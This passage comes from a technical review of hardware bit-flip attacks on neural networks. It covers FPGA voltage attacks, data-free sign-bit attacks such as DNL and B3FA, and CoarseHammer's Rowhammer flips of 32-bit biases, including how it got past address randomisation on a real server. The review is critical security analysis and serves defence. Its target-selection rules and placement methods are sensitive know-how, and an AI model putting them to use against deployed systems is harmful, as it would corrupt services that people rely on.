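The second attempt, Gerber's (2025) master's thesis *Adversarial Voltage Transients in Multi-Tenant FPGA Environments*, used the same model of board as Deep-Dup but attacked a different accelerator, which ran YOLOv3, the successor to YOLOv2. When Gerber repeatedly switched 12,000 power-drawing cells on and off, every output matched the normal one bit for bit, but with 13,000 the whole board crashed. Gerber found no setting in between that corrupted the outputs without crashing the board.

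Gerber did not time the dips to match the loading of particular weights or use a search. Deep-Dup depends on both, so Gerber's result is not a failed replication. But it suggests that an attacker may have to tune the attack to each accelerator, and that drawing slightly too much power can cause a crash. That would be a serious problem for a black-box attacker who needs thousands of trials.

### Whether customers share such chips

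Deep-Dup's attacker has to be using the FPGA while the victim's network runs on it. *SoK* (2020), a survey of the security of shared FPGAs, describes this kind of sharing as possible in principle but not in use. *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA* (2022) says that cloud companies avoid it because of security and privacy concerns, although they may let customers take turns using the whole chip. Taking turns would not give Deep-Dup's attacker the access it needs.

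The situation had not changed by October 2026. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (Etim, Erol and Szefer, 2026) reports that Amazon still gives each FPGA to one customer at a time in both its older F1 service and its replacement, F2. Rakin and colleagues had compared their test board to the FPGAs in F1, a service that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, scheduled for retirement in December 2025. The smallest F2 machine comes with one whole FPGA, according to AWS's *Announcing the general availability of Amazon EC2 F2.6xlarge* (2025).

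Etim and colleagues still expect sharing to become more common because it would make better use of expensive chips. Gerber suggests allowing sharing only for designs that the cloud company supplies, and requiring customers with their own circuits to rent a whole chip. That rule would keep Deep-Dup's attacker off the victim's chip, however much the attacker knew about the network.

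## B3FA and sign-bit attacks: no data, and only part of the weights

Deep-Dup's attacker doesn't need the weights but does need test images and thousands of outputs from the victim model. An attacker who has the weights can do without both, because the weights alone are enough to estimate fairly well which bits matter. B3FA, a 2024 attack, is meant to do this when the attacker is missing some of the weight bits.

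### Synthetic images in place of real ones

The earliest data-free attacks kept the gradient-based bit search but made up the images it needs. Many CNNs contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale each channel using a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ* from training. These numbers are a record of what real feature maps look like. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *ZeBRA*, start with random pixels, assign them a class at random, and adjust the pixels to minimise

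*λ*<sub>1</sub> × (loss for the assigned class) + *λ*<sub>2</sub> × Σ (‖*μ̃* − *μ*‖² + ‖*σ̃* − *σ*‖²).

*μ̃* and *σ̃* are the statistics of the synthetic images, the sum runs over the layers, and the two *λ* values set the balance between the terms. The images don't look like photographs, but they produce gradients that are useful for the search.

On ImageNet, ZeBRA destroyed an 8-bit ResNet-50 with an average of 4.7 bit flips, compared with 8.4 for the same search using 64 real images. ZeBRA's attacker can generate new batches until one works well, while an attacker with only one batch of real images is limited to the bits the search finds with it. But Park and colleagues used real validation images to decide when an attack had succeeded. When they used synthetic images for this too, the search tended to stop too early, leaving ResNet-50 with an average accuracy of 12.3%.

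Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues published the same idea a month later in *BDFA* (2021). Four bit flips reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 75.96% to 13.94%. On VGG16, 30 flips reduced accuracy to 11% when the attack used synthetic images and to 5.8% when it used real ones.

Both attacks need every weight and the batch-normalization statistics. A deployed network may no longer contain those statistics, because software for 8-bit networks can merge the normalization into the convolution before it, as Abumandour and colleagues describe.

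### Choosing sign bits by size and position

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, use no images at all. Their attack, Deep Neural Lesion (DNL), follows simple rules:

1. Consider only the weights in the network's first ten layers.
2. Rank them by absolute value.
3. Flip the sign bits of the largest ones, taking at most one weight from each kernel.

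The ranking by size has a rough justification. In a floating-point weight, flipping the sign bit turns *w* into −*w*, a change of 2|*w*|. Once training has finished, the slope of the loss is close to zero, so the effect of a change depends mainly on the curvature *H*:

Δ*L* ≈ ½(−2*w*)²*H* = 2*w*²*H*

If *H* is about the same for every weight in a layer, flipping the sign of the largest weight does the most damage, and the attacker can find that weight without data. But the formula is accurate only for small changes, and this attack makes the largest changes that sign flips can make.

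The restriction to early layers is based on experiments. In ShuffleNetV2, the largest weights are in the later layers. Galil and colleagues found that five flips among the largest weights in the whole network removed 0.39% of its accuracy, while a single flip among the largest weights in the first ten layers removed 93.9%.

The limit of one flip per kernel stops the flips from cancelling each other. Two sign flips in one kernel change its output by

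Δ*y* = −2(*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>).

Suppose an edge-detecting kernel has weights of 2 and −2 on neighbouring pixels, and both pixels have the value 0.5. Flipping the sign of the first weight changes the output by −2, and flipping the second changes it by +2, so flipping both leaves the output unchanged. Flips can also offset each other in real networks. MobileNetV3-Large lost 81% of its accuracy after two flips. A third flip in the same kernel as an earlier one reduced that loss to 47%, while a third flip in a different kernel raised it to 94%.

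Galil and colleagues also have some evidence that a weight's size is a good stand-in for its sensitivity. They shielded the weights that DNL ranks highest, then ran the gradient-based search, with real images, on the rest. An unprotected ResNet-50 had lost 94% of its accuracy after up to ten flips. Shielding 250 weights reduced this loss to 39%, and shielding 1% of the weights reduced it to 1.3%. Size was a poorer guide in MobileNetV2, which still lost 44% of its accuracy with 1% of its weights shielded.

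### Flip counts with and without data

The table gives the number of flips and the relative loss of accuracy that Galil and colleagues report on ImageNet. A loss of 99.7% leaves ResNet-50 with about 0.2% accuracy, close to random guessing.

| Network | Gradient search with real images | ZeBRA | DNL | DNL with one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 17 flips, 99.6% | Not given | 17 flips, 98.2% | 17 flips, 98.2% |
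| VGG-11 | 17 flips, 99.7% | 8 flips, 99.8% | 3 flips, 99.9% | 2 flips, 99.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 5 flips, 99.7% | 5 flips, 99.7% | 8 flips, 99.7% | 1 flip, 99.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 3 flips, 99.8% | 2 flips, 99.7% | 2 flips, 99.8% | 2 flips, 99.9% |

DNL did about as well as the searches on these networks, and much better on VGG-11. The number of flips gradient search needs depends heavily on which images the attacker has. In 50 runs by Park and colleagues, it took from 2 to 30 flips to destroy ResNet-50. DNL avoids this variation because it always picks the same weights, but that also means the attacker can't try another batch of images to get a better result.

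After ten flips, 43 of the 48 ImageNet networks in the study had lost more than 60% of their accuracy, but ConvNeXt-Base had lost only 28% and EfficientNet-B5 22%. In one comparison, Galil and colleagues report that DNL caused a 99.8% loss on Inception-v3 after two flips. That comparison is best ignored, because their detailed results for the same network give a loss of 2% after two flips and 96.8% after ten.

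The last column of the table is for a variant that passes one image of random noise through the network and calculates the slope *g* of the summed class scores with respect to each weight. It then ranks the weights by

|*w*| + |*wg* + ½*w*²*g*²|.

According to the abstract, two sign flips reduce ResNet-50's accuracy by 99.8%. That matches the results for this variant but not for plain DNL, which reduced accuracy by only 40% with five flips and needed eight to destroy the network.

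Galil and colleagues present the single pass as a slight relaxation of their threat model. The attacker has to do more computing but needs no extra knowledge, because anyone who has the architecture and all the weights can build a private copy and run random noise through it as often as they like.

### Sign bits in 8-bit weights

It is unclear whether these results apply to ordinary 8-bit networks. Galil and colleagues describe the networks in their main comparison as 8-bit, but an appendix gives the same figures for full-precision networks. DNL's algorithm replaces *w* with −*w*, which is what a sign flip does to a floating-point number. In the usual 8-bit format, flipping the sign bit moves the weight by 128 steps. For example, it turns 120 (01111000) into −8 (11111000), and reaching −120 (10001000) would take four flips. So either the 8-bit networks used a format with a separate sign bit,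 or the experiments changed weights in ways that a single bit flip could not.

In floating-point networks, however, an attacker can often do serious damage without knowing any weights by flipping top exponent bits. Galil and colleagues argue that sign bits usually do more damage per flip in image networks, but in their own comparison after ten flips, sign bits did more damage in six of eleven networks and exponent bits in the other five. DNL's evidence is therefore strongest for floating-point networks, where the attacker least needs to know the weights.

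The experiments also don't test flipping the bits in real hardware. Galil and colleagues list Rowhammer among the ways to flip them, along with malicious software that controls the whole operating system. An attacker who controls the operating system could overwrite every weight, so a low flip count matters mainly for Rowhammer. A Rowhammer attacker needs the particular sign bits that DNL selects to be stored in weak memory cells.

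### How B3FA chooses bits

*A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2024) presents B3FA. Its attacker has no images and has recovered only some of the weight bits, by using Rowhammer to read memory as in *DeepSteal*, whereas DNL's attacker can read every weight. B3FA used an attack based on the size of the weights a year before Galil and colleagues, who believed that they were the first to evaluate one.

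B3FA starts by scoring every filter, which is another word for a kernel with all its input channels. The score is the filter's L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, divided by the number of weights:

*I*(*F*) = √(Σ *w*²) / (*C* × *K* × *K*)

*C* is the number of input channels and *K* is the height and width of the filter. Ghavami and colleagues reason that filters with larger weights produce larger values in the feature map and so influence the answer more. They divide by the number of weights so that large filters don't score highest just because of their size.

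This correction goes too far, because a filter with *n* weights of typical size *r* has norm *r*√*n*, and dividing by *n* gives *r*/√*n*. A filter in VGG16's first convolution has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights, and one in a later layer has 256 × 3 × 3 = 2,304. If their weights are of similar size, the early filter scores about nine times higher. The formula therefore favors small filters, which are often in the early layers that DNL selects by rule. This bias may help B3FA more than the reasoning behind the formula does.

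The attacker takes the filter with the highest score, finds its largest weight in absolute value and marks that weight's sign bit for flipping. The attacker then recalculates the filter's score as if the bit were flipped, and repeats the process until the list of marked bits is long enough. B3FA assumes the usual 8-bit format, and each flip is meant to bring the largest weight close to zero. For example, flipping the sign bit of a weight between 96 and 127 changes it to a value between −32 and −1.

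But in this format a sign-bit flip changes a small weight just as much as a large one, so 5 becomes −123. DNL is justified in floating-point networks because larger weights produce larger changes, but that argument does not apply here. B3FA's choice within a filter can help only if large weights are in more sensitive positions. That is plausible, since training presumably gives large weights to the inputs that matter, but the attacker cannot check this.

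### Filling in the missing bits

To calculate the scores, the attacker needs a value for every weight. Most weights in a convolution are close to zero, so B3FA fills in the missing bits to bring each weight as close to zero as possible. It does this by giving every missing bit the same value as the sign bit, which works for negative weights because −1 is 11111111 in this format. If the sign bit is missing too, the attacker tries both signs and keeps the result closer to zero.

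Take the weight 0.15625 from the start of the report, which an 8-bit network stores as 20, or 00010100. Suppose the attacker has failed to recover the sign bit and the bits worth 32 and 4:

| Version | Bits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered | ?0?10?00 | Unknown |
| Completed as a positive number | 00010000 | 16 |
| Completed as a negative number | 10110100 | −76 |
| True weight | 00010100 | 20 |

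The attacker keeps 16, which is only four steps from the true value.

The rule never makes a weight look larger in magnitude than it is, because the true value is always one of the possible completions and the rule picks the smallest. Any weight that looks large to the attacker is therefore large, a useful property that Ghavami and colleagues do not mention. Setting every missing bit to 0 can instead make a small weight look large. For example, −5 is 11111011, and replacing the bit worth 64 with a 0 turns it into −69.

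The drawback is that the attacker overlooks many large weights. If the sign bit of 120 is missing, for example, the attacker concludes that the weight is −8. A weight of 96 or more looks that large only if the attacker has recovered its sign bit and the bits worth 64 and 32. If bits go missing independently, an attacker with 90% of them would recognise about 73% of these weights (0.9³). That falls to 51% with 80% of the bits and 22% with 60%. The attack needs only a few dozen weights, so it can still work when many are overlooked, but those may include the best targets.

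### Damage by share of weights recovered

Ghavami and colleagues tested MobileNetV2, VGG16 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using ten memory modules of the older DDR3 type and up to 100 flips. These are some of their results for CIFAR-100, where random guessing gives 1%:

| Network | Accuracy before | Share recovered | Flips | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 69.84% | 80% | 20 | 8–9% |
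| MobileNetV2 | 69.84% | 60% | 20 | About 50% |
| MobileNetV2 | 69.84% | 60% | 100 | About 8% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.96% | 90% | 20 | About 32% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.96% | 60% | 100 | About 40% |

An attacker with 60% of MobileNetV2's weights could do the same damage as one with 80%, but needed up to five times as many bit flips. Recovering 90% of the weights took about twice as long as recovering 70%. An attacker on a machine with many weak cells might therefore do better to stop recovering weights early and flip more bits.

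At 60% recovery, ResNet-50 kept more than half its accuracy even after 100 flips. That is serious damage, but it does not support the claim that B3FA destroyed every network at every recovery rate. Ghavami and colleagues suggest that small networks suffer more because they have fewer missing bits in total. A better explanation may be that many of MobileNetV2's filters have only nine weights, so losing the largest one changes the filter a great deal. Park and colleagues point out that the next layer in such networks then mixes the corrupted channel into all of its own channels.

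When the attacker knew 90% of the weights of ResNet-50, B3FA reduced accuracy by 44 percentage points after 20 bit flips. Gradient search reduced it by at most 2 points after 100 flips, even though it had real images. With all the weights, the two attacks gave comparable results.

However, Ghavami and colleagues filled in the missing bits at random for gradient search and used their own rule only for B3FA. With a tenth of the sign bits missing and half of the guesses wrong, about 5% of the weights in the attacker's copy would be off by roughly half the layer's full range or more. In ResNet-50, that is more than a million weights, while a dozen well-chosen errors can be enough to ruin the network's accuracy. The copy would probably classify nothing correctly, and its gradients would be meaningless. Gradient search might have done much better if the missing bits had been filled in towards zero.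 The experiment shows that B3FA as a whole beats gradient search with randomly filled bits, but it doesn't show that ranking by size is better than ranking by gradient when weights are missing.

### What "semi-black-box" means here

Ghavami and colleagues call B3FA a semi-black-box attack, and their comparison table lists both the weights and the architecture as partially known. This is accurate for the weights, but the attacker first tries to recover the exact architecture through a side channel. The attacker then uses the layer dimensions to work out where each weight is in memory.

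All the reported results vary the share of the weights recovered, not the share of the architecture. The introduction promises a discussion of attacks with a partly recovered architecture, but the final section covers only defences. Although this is untested, the scoring rule might still work when parts of the architecture are unknown, since it uses the size of each filter but not the order of the layers or the connections between them.

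The label "semi-black box" makes more sense as a description of what the attacker knows at the start. In *DeepSteal*, Rakin and colleagues had already used it for an attacker who knows the architecture but none of the weights in advance. B3FA's attacker starts with neither, but by the time they choose a bit to flip, they have the full architecture, most of the weight bits and the number format. That is more than the gray-box attacker in NIST's example has.

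B3FA may also require read access to the victim's weight file, because it flips the chosen bits with DeepHammer's technique, which relied on that access. An attacker who could read the file would have no reason to recover the weights bit by bit.

### The 2026 re-test

Abumandour and colleagues retested B3FA on six CNNs, using simulated memory in which few cells can flip. The attacker knew 90% of the weight bits and could flip up to 32 sign bits, but only those stored in cells that can flip. They counted a run as a success if the network's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing or below. B3FA succeeded only on ResNet8, which has 77,700 parameters, and in at most 2% of runs.

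Much of the difference from the original results comes from how success is defined. Ghavami and colleagues' best-known result, MobileNetV2 at 8–9% accuracy, would count as a failure in the re-test because it is well above the 1% that random guessing gives on CIFAR-100. The re-test also allowed a third as many flips. Apart from ResNet-50, it used different networks, and its datasets had between two and about a dozen classes instead of 100. When Abumandour and colleagues also tried a weaker criterion, a 10% relative loss of accuracy, B3FA did better than their own attack in one of 24 combinations of network and memory.

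B3FA's success also depends on the memory. The worst case for the attacker was a memory with 0.01 weak cells per million bits, of which the attacker had examined one gibibyte. Those 8.6 billion bits would contain about 86 weak cells. Only one bit in each 8-bit weight is a sign bit, so B3FA can use roughly 11 of those cells. The attacker can choose which part of the network to place over each cell, but the highest-ranked weights will rarely line up with one. DeepHammer's attacker, who has all the weights and test images, also failed on every network in this memory, so B3FA would probably have failed there even with the last 10% of the weights.

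Abumandour and colleagues attribute B3FA's poor results to the size of its flips, each of which moves a weight by only 128 steps, but this can't be the whole explanation. Gradient search's flips on 8-bit weights are no larger, yet when every chosen bit could be flipped, 6 to 19 flips reduced four of the six networks to random guessing. B3FA's flips must also have been in less harmful places, either because ranking by size finds harmful bits less well than gradient search does or because the best targets could not be flipped in that memory. Testing B3FA on the same networks with every sign bit available would separate these two causes, but Abumandour and colleagues do not report such a test.

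## CoarseHammer: an attack that needs the architecture but no weights or data

B3FA and DNL search for damaging weights using less information than gradient search does. Abumandour and colleagues present CoarseHammer, which flips bits in the few small arrays that a quantized network keeps at higher precision, rather than in the weights. In a CNN, these arrays are mainly the 32-bit biases. They call the arrays high-precision tensors, a tensor being any stored array of numbers.

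Abumandour and colleagues tested how much more fragile the high-precision tensors are than the 8-bit ones by flipping single random bits in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by a median of 75 percentage points when the bit was in a high-precision tensor and by a median of 0 when it was in an 8-bit tensor. A flip in a high-precision tensor typically changed 54% of the values inside the network by more than a tenth, compared with 1% for a flip in an 8-bit tensor.

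Storing a network in 8-bit form makes its weights more robust to bit flips, but not the network as a whole. *TFL* (2026), a paper on attacks against language models, repeats the usual view that the whole network becomes more robust. In the six CNNs that Abumandour and colleagues studied, 8-bit tensors hold between 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits, so a random flip nearly always lands in a weight. Tests with random flips therefore appear to support the usual view.

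### Why a flipped bias does so much damage

Biases are stored in 32 bits partly because they must be added to a 32-bit sum. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) gives another reason. A layer adds each bias to many outputs, so a rounding error in the bias would shift all of them in the same direction. A flipped bit in the bias also shifts them all in the same direction, but by much more.

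In their scheme, a layer adds up its products and its bias, then multiplies the total by

*M* = *S*<sub>w</sub>*S*<sub>x</sub> / *S*<sub>y</sub>

to get an 8-bit output. *S*<sub>w</sub>, *S*<sub>x</sub> and *S*<sub>y</sub> are the scales of the layer's weights, inputs and outputs. If the lowest bit of a bias is bit 0, flipping bit *k* moves every output in that channel by *M* × 2<sup>*k*</sup> steps, whatever number the bias held before.

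Jacob and colleagues always found *M* to be between 0 and 1. If *M* is 1/1,024, flipping any of the lowest ten bits of a 32-bit bias moves the outputs by less than one step, which hardly matters. Flipping bit 18 moves them by 256 steps, the full width of the 8-bit range. So a flip in any of the top 14 bits pushes practically the entire channel to one end of the range, at every position and for every image. A flip in an 8-bit weight changes the sum by at most 128 × 255 = 32,640, or about 32 steps of the output, and the change is that large only where the input is strong.

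The stored value determines the direction of the change but not its size. An upward shift fills the channel with the largest possible value. In a network with ReLU, a downward shift leaves the channel at zero, which is probably less harmful because the network only loses that channel. An attacker who does not know the biases cannot tell which will happen.

A parameter with few bits can also be fragile. Gongye and Fei found in *One Flip Away from Chaos* (2024) that a network can fail after one bit flip in a scaling factor, the number that converts a layer's sums back to 8 bits. In their example, flipping the top bit of an 8-bit scaling factor changes it from 134 to 6, and most of the layer's outputs then fall at the two ends of the range. They tried single flips like this in each layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, and more than half reduced its accuracy to random guessing. In ResNet-50,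 35% of the flips did the same.

The whole layer shares this factor, so an error in it affects every output, but few bits store it. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) makes the same point about the scale and zero-point of a quantized layer. In a layer with 36,864 8-bit weights, a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit zero-point, only about one bit in 7,400 belongs to the scale or zero-point.

Gongye and Fei's work also shows where CoarseHammer would struggle. They flipped every bit of a small digit-reading network on an AMD accelerator whose tools quantize networks to 8 bits. In the region that held the weights and biases, only 0.33% of the flips had severe effects. The worst were in the top two bits of the output layer's biases, and even those left accuracy at 46% or more, down from 93%. Similarly, Hong and colleagues found no vulnerable parameters in their 8-bit LeNet, which apparently had no 32-bit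 biases. Storing biases in 8 bits would therefore remove most of what CoarseHammer exploits, though the network might lose some accuracy in normal use.

### Finding the targets from the architecture

An attacker can tell which of a network's numbers use more bits without inspecting the network, because the software follows fixed rules. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, which covers a common system for running networks on small devices, requires 8-bit weights and 32-bit biases in every convolution and fully connected layer. Each layer has one bias per output channel, so an attacker who knows the layer sizes can calculate how much memory the weights and biases take. For example, a convolution with 64 filters, each covering 3×3 positions in 64 channels, has 36,864 bytes of weights and 256 bytes of biases.

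The attacker does have to know which software the victim uses. According to *Bias in MobileNet V2 int8 model*, a discussion on the PyTorch forum, one of the framework's two calculation libraries converts biases to 32-bit integers and the other leaves them in floating point. Biases are wide in both formats, but the harmful bits are in different places.

CoarseHammer ranks a CNN's 32-bit tensors from lowest to highest by their number of elements divided by the number of operations that read them. A tensor of 64 values that eight operations read scores 8, so it ranks ahead of a tensor of 16 values that one operation reads, which scores 16. Small tensors are often in the early layers, which have the fewest channels. In ResNet-18, most of the targets are in the first convolution and the group of layers after it. DNL selects targets in the same part of the network by a different rule.

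### Further training

Unlike a list of weight bits from gradient search, which can go out of date when the owner retrains the network, CoarseHammer's list stays valid unless the owner changes the architecture or the number format. Retraining changes the values of the biases, which the attack doesn't use, but not their number or width.

Abumandour and colleagues tested this by training their six CNNs for another 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and flipping up to four bits at the start of each epoch. On four of the networks, every run reached random-guess accuracy, after a median of at most 18 flips. On ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, training partly repaired the damage between flips, so only 92% of ResNet-18 runs and 44% of ResNet-50 runs reached random guessing at any point. Average accuracy still fell from 94.7% to 16.4% on ResNet-18 and from 96.1% to 24.6% on ResNet-50.

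The test assumes that the victim trains the same copy that the attacker is corrupting and keeps the scales fixed. A victim who trained a separate copy and then loaded it would erase the earlier flips, and the attacker would have to start again, but with the same targets.

### Results when every chosen bit flips

The first tests of the attack itself assumed that the attacker could flip any chosen bit, regardless of the limits of real memory. In each of 1,000 runs per network, CoarseHammer flipped random bits in the high-precision tensors, up to 32 for a CNN. A run succeeded if the network's accuracy fell to or below what it would get by always guessing the most common class.

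For every CNN, at least 89.8% of the runs succeeded. ResNet-50 was the hardest, with a median of 14 flips per successful run. The median was between 2 and 4 flips for four of the others (ResNet-8, ResNet-18, DenseNet121 and DS-CNN, a network that recognizes spoken commands). Gradient search took between 6 and 19 flips on those four.

So an attacker who picked bits at random did better than one with all the weights and a set of test data. This is more because Rakin and colleagues designed the gradient search for the quantized weights than because knowledge of the network has little value. An informed attacker could extend the search to the biases. Abumandour and colleagues mention SBFA, a search against language models that already includes biases and normalization values.

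They also tested four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, in which the main targets are floating-point normalization weights. Many flips land in the mantissa and have little effect, so these models needed more flips. At least 81.5% of the runs reduced them to random guessing on multiple-choice questions within 64 flips, so the success rates for all ten models range from 81.5% to 100%.

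Storing the weights in fewer bits did not protect the network, because the biases stay at 32 bits. With 4-bit or 6-bit weights, the attack succeeded in 94.6–98.7% of runs on ResNet-8 and ResNet-18.

The result for ResNet-50 is less settled than the others. *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge* (Abumandour, 2024), a master's thesis, had already found the same weak point by flipping every bit of three small quantized networks. But in the thesis, no practical number of random flips in the high-precision tensors reduced ResNet-50 to random guessing, and it took a median of 21 flips just to reduce its accuracy by a tenth. CoarseHammer may do better partly because it favors small tensors. The thesis also used a different framework, and its ResNet-50 started at 84.5% accuracy instead of 96.1%. How fragile the biases are may depend a good deal on how the owner trained and quantized the network.

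### The chance of hitting any target bit or an exact one

In real memory, the attacker can flip only bits that lie in weak cells. The operating system handles memory in pages of 4 KiB, each stored in a physical memory frame of the same size. The attacker can influence which frame a page goes into but cannot move data within the page. A weak cell is therefore useful only if its position in the frame matches the position of a target bit in the page.

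Abumandour and colleagues calculate how likely this is, using the following quantities:

- *p* is the probability that any given cell is weak.
- *m* is the number of frames that the attacker has examined for weak cells.
- *C* is the number of pages that contain target bits.
- *L* is the total number of target bits, so a target page contains *L*/*C* of them on average.
- *r* is the number of exact bits that an attack needs, if it needs exact ones.

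Divide the frames equally, so that each target page has *m*/*C* frames to choose from. For a page with *L<sub>c</sub>* target bits, a single frame is useless with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*L<sub>c</sub>*</sup>, because none of the *L<sub>c</sub>* matching cells may be weak. The attacker fails completely only if every frame is useless for its page. Multiplying these probabilities over all the frames and pages gives (1 − *p*)<sup>*mL*/*C*</sup>, and so the chance of landing at least one flip is

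*P*<sub>any</sub> = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*mL*/*C*</sup>.

An attack that needs *r* exact bits has the best chance when each bit is in a different page. Each page then has *m*/*r* frames to choose from, and each frame has a single matching cell. The chance for one bit is about *mp*/*r*, as long as that is small, and all *r* bits have to succeed:

*P*<sub>exact</sub> ≈ (*mp*/*r*)<sup>*r*</sup>.

For 1 GiB of memory with 0.01 flippable bits per million, *m* is 262,144 and *p* is 10<sup>−8</sup>, so the chance for one exact bit is 262,144 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, or about 0.26%. The same figure follows from the roughly 86 weak cells in such a memory, each of which has a 1 in 32,768 chance of being at the required position. For two exact bits, the chance is about 1.7 in a million. For 28, the average number that a white-box attack needed on a ResNet-20, it is about 2 × 10<sup>−113</sup>.

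Any-bit placement succeeds with a probability of at least 94.8% on each of the six CNNs. For the network with the lowest probability, the formula implies that an average target page contains about 1,130 target bits, equivalent to 35 biases. Each weak cell then has a 3.4% chance of matching a target bit, so an attacker with 86 weak cells can expect about three matches.

The 94.8% is probably too high for real chips because the calculation ignores that a weak cell flips in a particular direction. If half of the matching cells already hold the value they would flip to, the chance drops to about 77%. The chance for one exact bit also drops, by half, so any-bit placement keeps its advantage.

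Weak cells cluster, but the formula also treats cells as independent. *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) reports up to four flips in a single 64-bit word on memory with only one flip per million bits. If cells were independent, the chance of four flips in a given word would be less than one in 10<sup>18</sup>. Clustering leaves fewer frames with a weak cell, which hurts an attacker who can use any such frame.

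### Sparse memory in simulation

One successful bit flip is often not enough to destroy a network's accuracy, so Abumandour and colleagues also simulated the full attack. They generated 400 random patterns of weak cells for each combination of network and memory, and gave the same patterns to CoarseHammer and three earlier attacks: the original gradient search, DeepHammer and B3FA. At 0.01 flippable bits per million, CoarseHammer reduced networks to random guessing in up to 84% of runs, depending on the network, while the other three attacks never did. CoarseHammer also succeeded more often than the others on every network at every higher density tested.

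The original gradient search failed because, as the exact-bit formula suggests, it fixes its list of bits before looking at the memory, and few of those bits can flip. *ROBBIN* (Fei, 2026) describes a similar problem with backdoor attacks, which vary greatly from one memory chip to another when the attacker plans them without regard to the chip. Unintended flips nearby make this worse. ROBBIN therefore records the chip's flips first and includes all of them in the plan. CoarseHammer needs such a plan less because extra flips in a bias only add to the damage.

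But the formula does not explain why DeepHammer failed, since DeepHammer does not depend on a fixed list of bits. On the two sparsest memories, it flipped more bits than CoarseHammer on every network, but those bits were in 8-bit weights, and the few flips available did too little damage. CoarseHammer's advantage over DeepHammer therefore comes from the damage each flip does. When a loss of one tenth of the original accuracy counted as success, DeepHammer did better in four of 24 combinations of network and memory.

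### The attack on a real server

Abumandour and colleagues then ran CoarseHammer on an Intel server with two Samsung DDR4 memory modules that had built-in Rowhammer protection. The victim was a separate program that loaded its network with PyTorch. Unlike DeepHammer's attacker, who could read the model file, CoarseHammer's attacker had no access to it.

Address space layout randomization, a safeguard, changed the biases' location in memory each time the victim started. The attacker found the range of likely locations by running a dummy network with the same architecture and random weights, since the framework reserves memory according to the tensors' shapes and number formats. The attacker did not know which target page was in which frame and did not need to. With 32 prepared frames, the results for the CNNs were as follows.

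| Network | Accuracy before | Random guessing | Average flips in target tensors | Median accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 78.0% | 11.2% | 3.0 | 11.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 95.9% | 11.2% | 13.9 | 10.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.1% | 11.2% | 10.0 | 13.4% |
| DenseNet121 | 82.2% | 11.2% | 2.5 | 11.5% |
| MobileNetV1 | 85.4% | 50.0% | 5.3 | 50.2% |
| DS-CNN | 92.0% | 9.6% | 2.4 | 9.0% |

MobileNetV1 only classifies pictures by whether they contain a person, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. All four language models fell to a median accuracy of 25%, the guessing level for questions with four options. The attack crashed the victim's program in fewer than 3% of runs.

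These are strong results for an attacker who knows none of the parameters, but a median does not show how often the attack failed. The server's memory was far from sparse, so only the simulations support the claim about sparse memory. In the part of the server's memory that Abumandour and colleagues describe in detail, 37.4 bits per million could flip, about 3,700 times as many as in the sparsest simulation.

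An attacker may rarely encounter memory with so few flips. *BLACKSMITH* (2022), which introduced the method that Abumandour and colleagues used to get past the built-in protection, reports flips on all 40 DDR4 modules tested. By the any-bit formula, CoarseHammer would have at least a 94.8% chance of landing a flip on each module.

### What the attacker still needs

The paper's title describes an attack "without Knowledge of Model Parameters", and the experiments support this. In the thesis, Abumandour called the attack's predecessor semi-black-box, though by NIST's example it would be gray-box.

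The attacker must know the architecture in detail. Abumandour and colleagues assume that the attacker has already recovered the size of every tensor and how the layers connect, and cite earlier side-channel attacks as evidence that this is possible. For the real-machine attack, the attacker must also know how the victim's framework and operating system allocate memory, and must have the victim's program in order to run the dummy network in it. An owner who used unusual software, or changed the order in which it reserves memory, might defeat the placement method without hiding anything about the network.

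Like other Rowhammer attackers, a CoarseHammer attacker needs a program on the victim's machine, memory that Rowhammer can affect, and time to look for weak cells. Abumandour points out in the thesis that the bit flips disappear when the owner reloads the network from storage, so the attacker may have to repeat the attack.

CoarseHammer is an untargeted attack, and a classifier reduced to random guessing is easy to notice. An attacker can also use biases for a targeted attack. Abumandour and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment that forced a particular misclassification by changing one bias, but choosing which bias to change and by how much requires the kind of knowledge that CoarseHammer doesn't need.

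The CNN tests used tasks with between two and about a dozen classes, so they do not show how many flips would reduce a thousand-class ImageNet network to 0.1% accuracy. Gongye and Fei's results for scaling factors suggest that such networks have similar weak points, but scaling factors are different parameters from those attacked in the CNN tests.

CoarseHammer's real-machine test also covered only a server's main memory, not the graphics memory that Lin and colleagues attacked. Some accelerators keep their biases in on-chip memory, which Rowhammer cannot reach. Lasers can cause errors in that memory, as can another customer's circuit on a shared FPGA, but Abumandour and colleagues did not test whether biases are as easy to exploit by those methods.

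## Attacks on program code and embedded devices

The attacker in CoarseHammer needs to know the network's architecture but not its weights. An attacker who corrupts the code that runs the network may not need to know either, because many networks share the same code. This attacker does need to know the victim's software, often down to the exact version of one file.

### One jump in a shared library

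*Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents FrameFlip, an attack that uses Rowhammer to flip one bit in OpenBLAS, the mathematics library that Yan and colleagues also tested.

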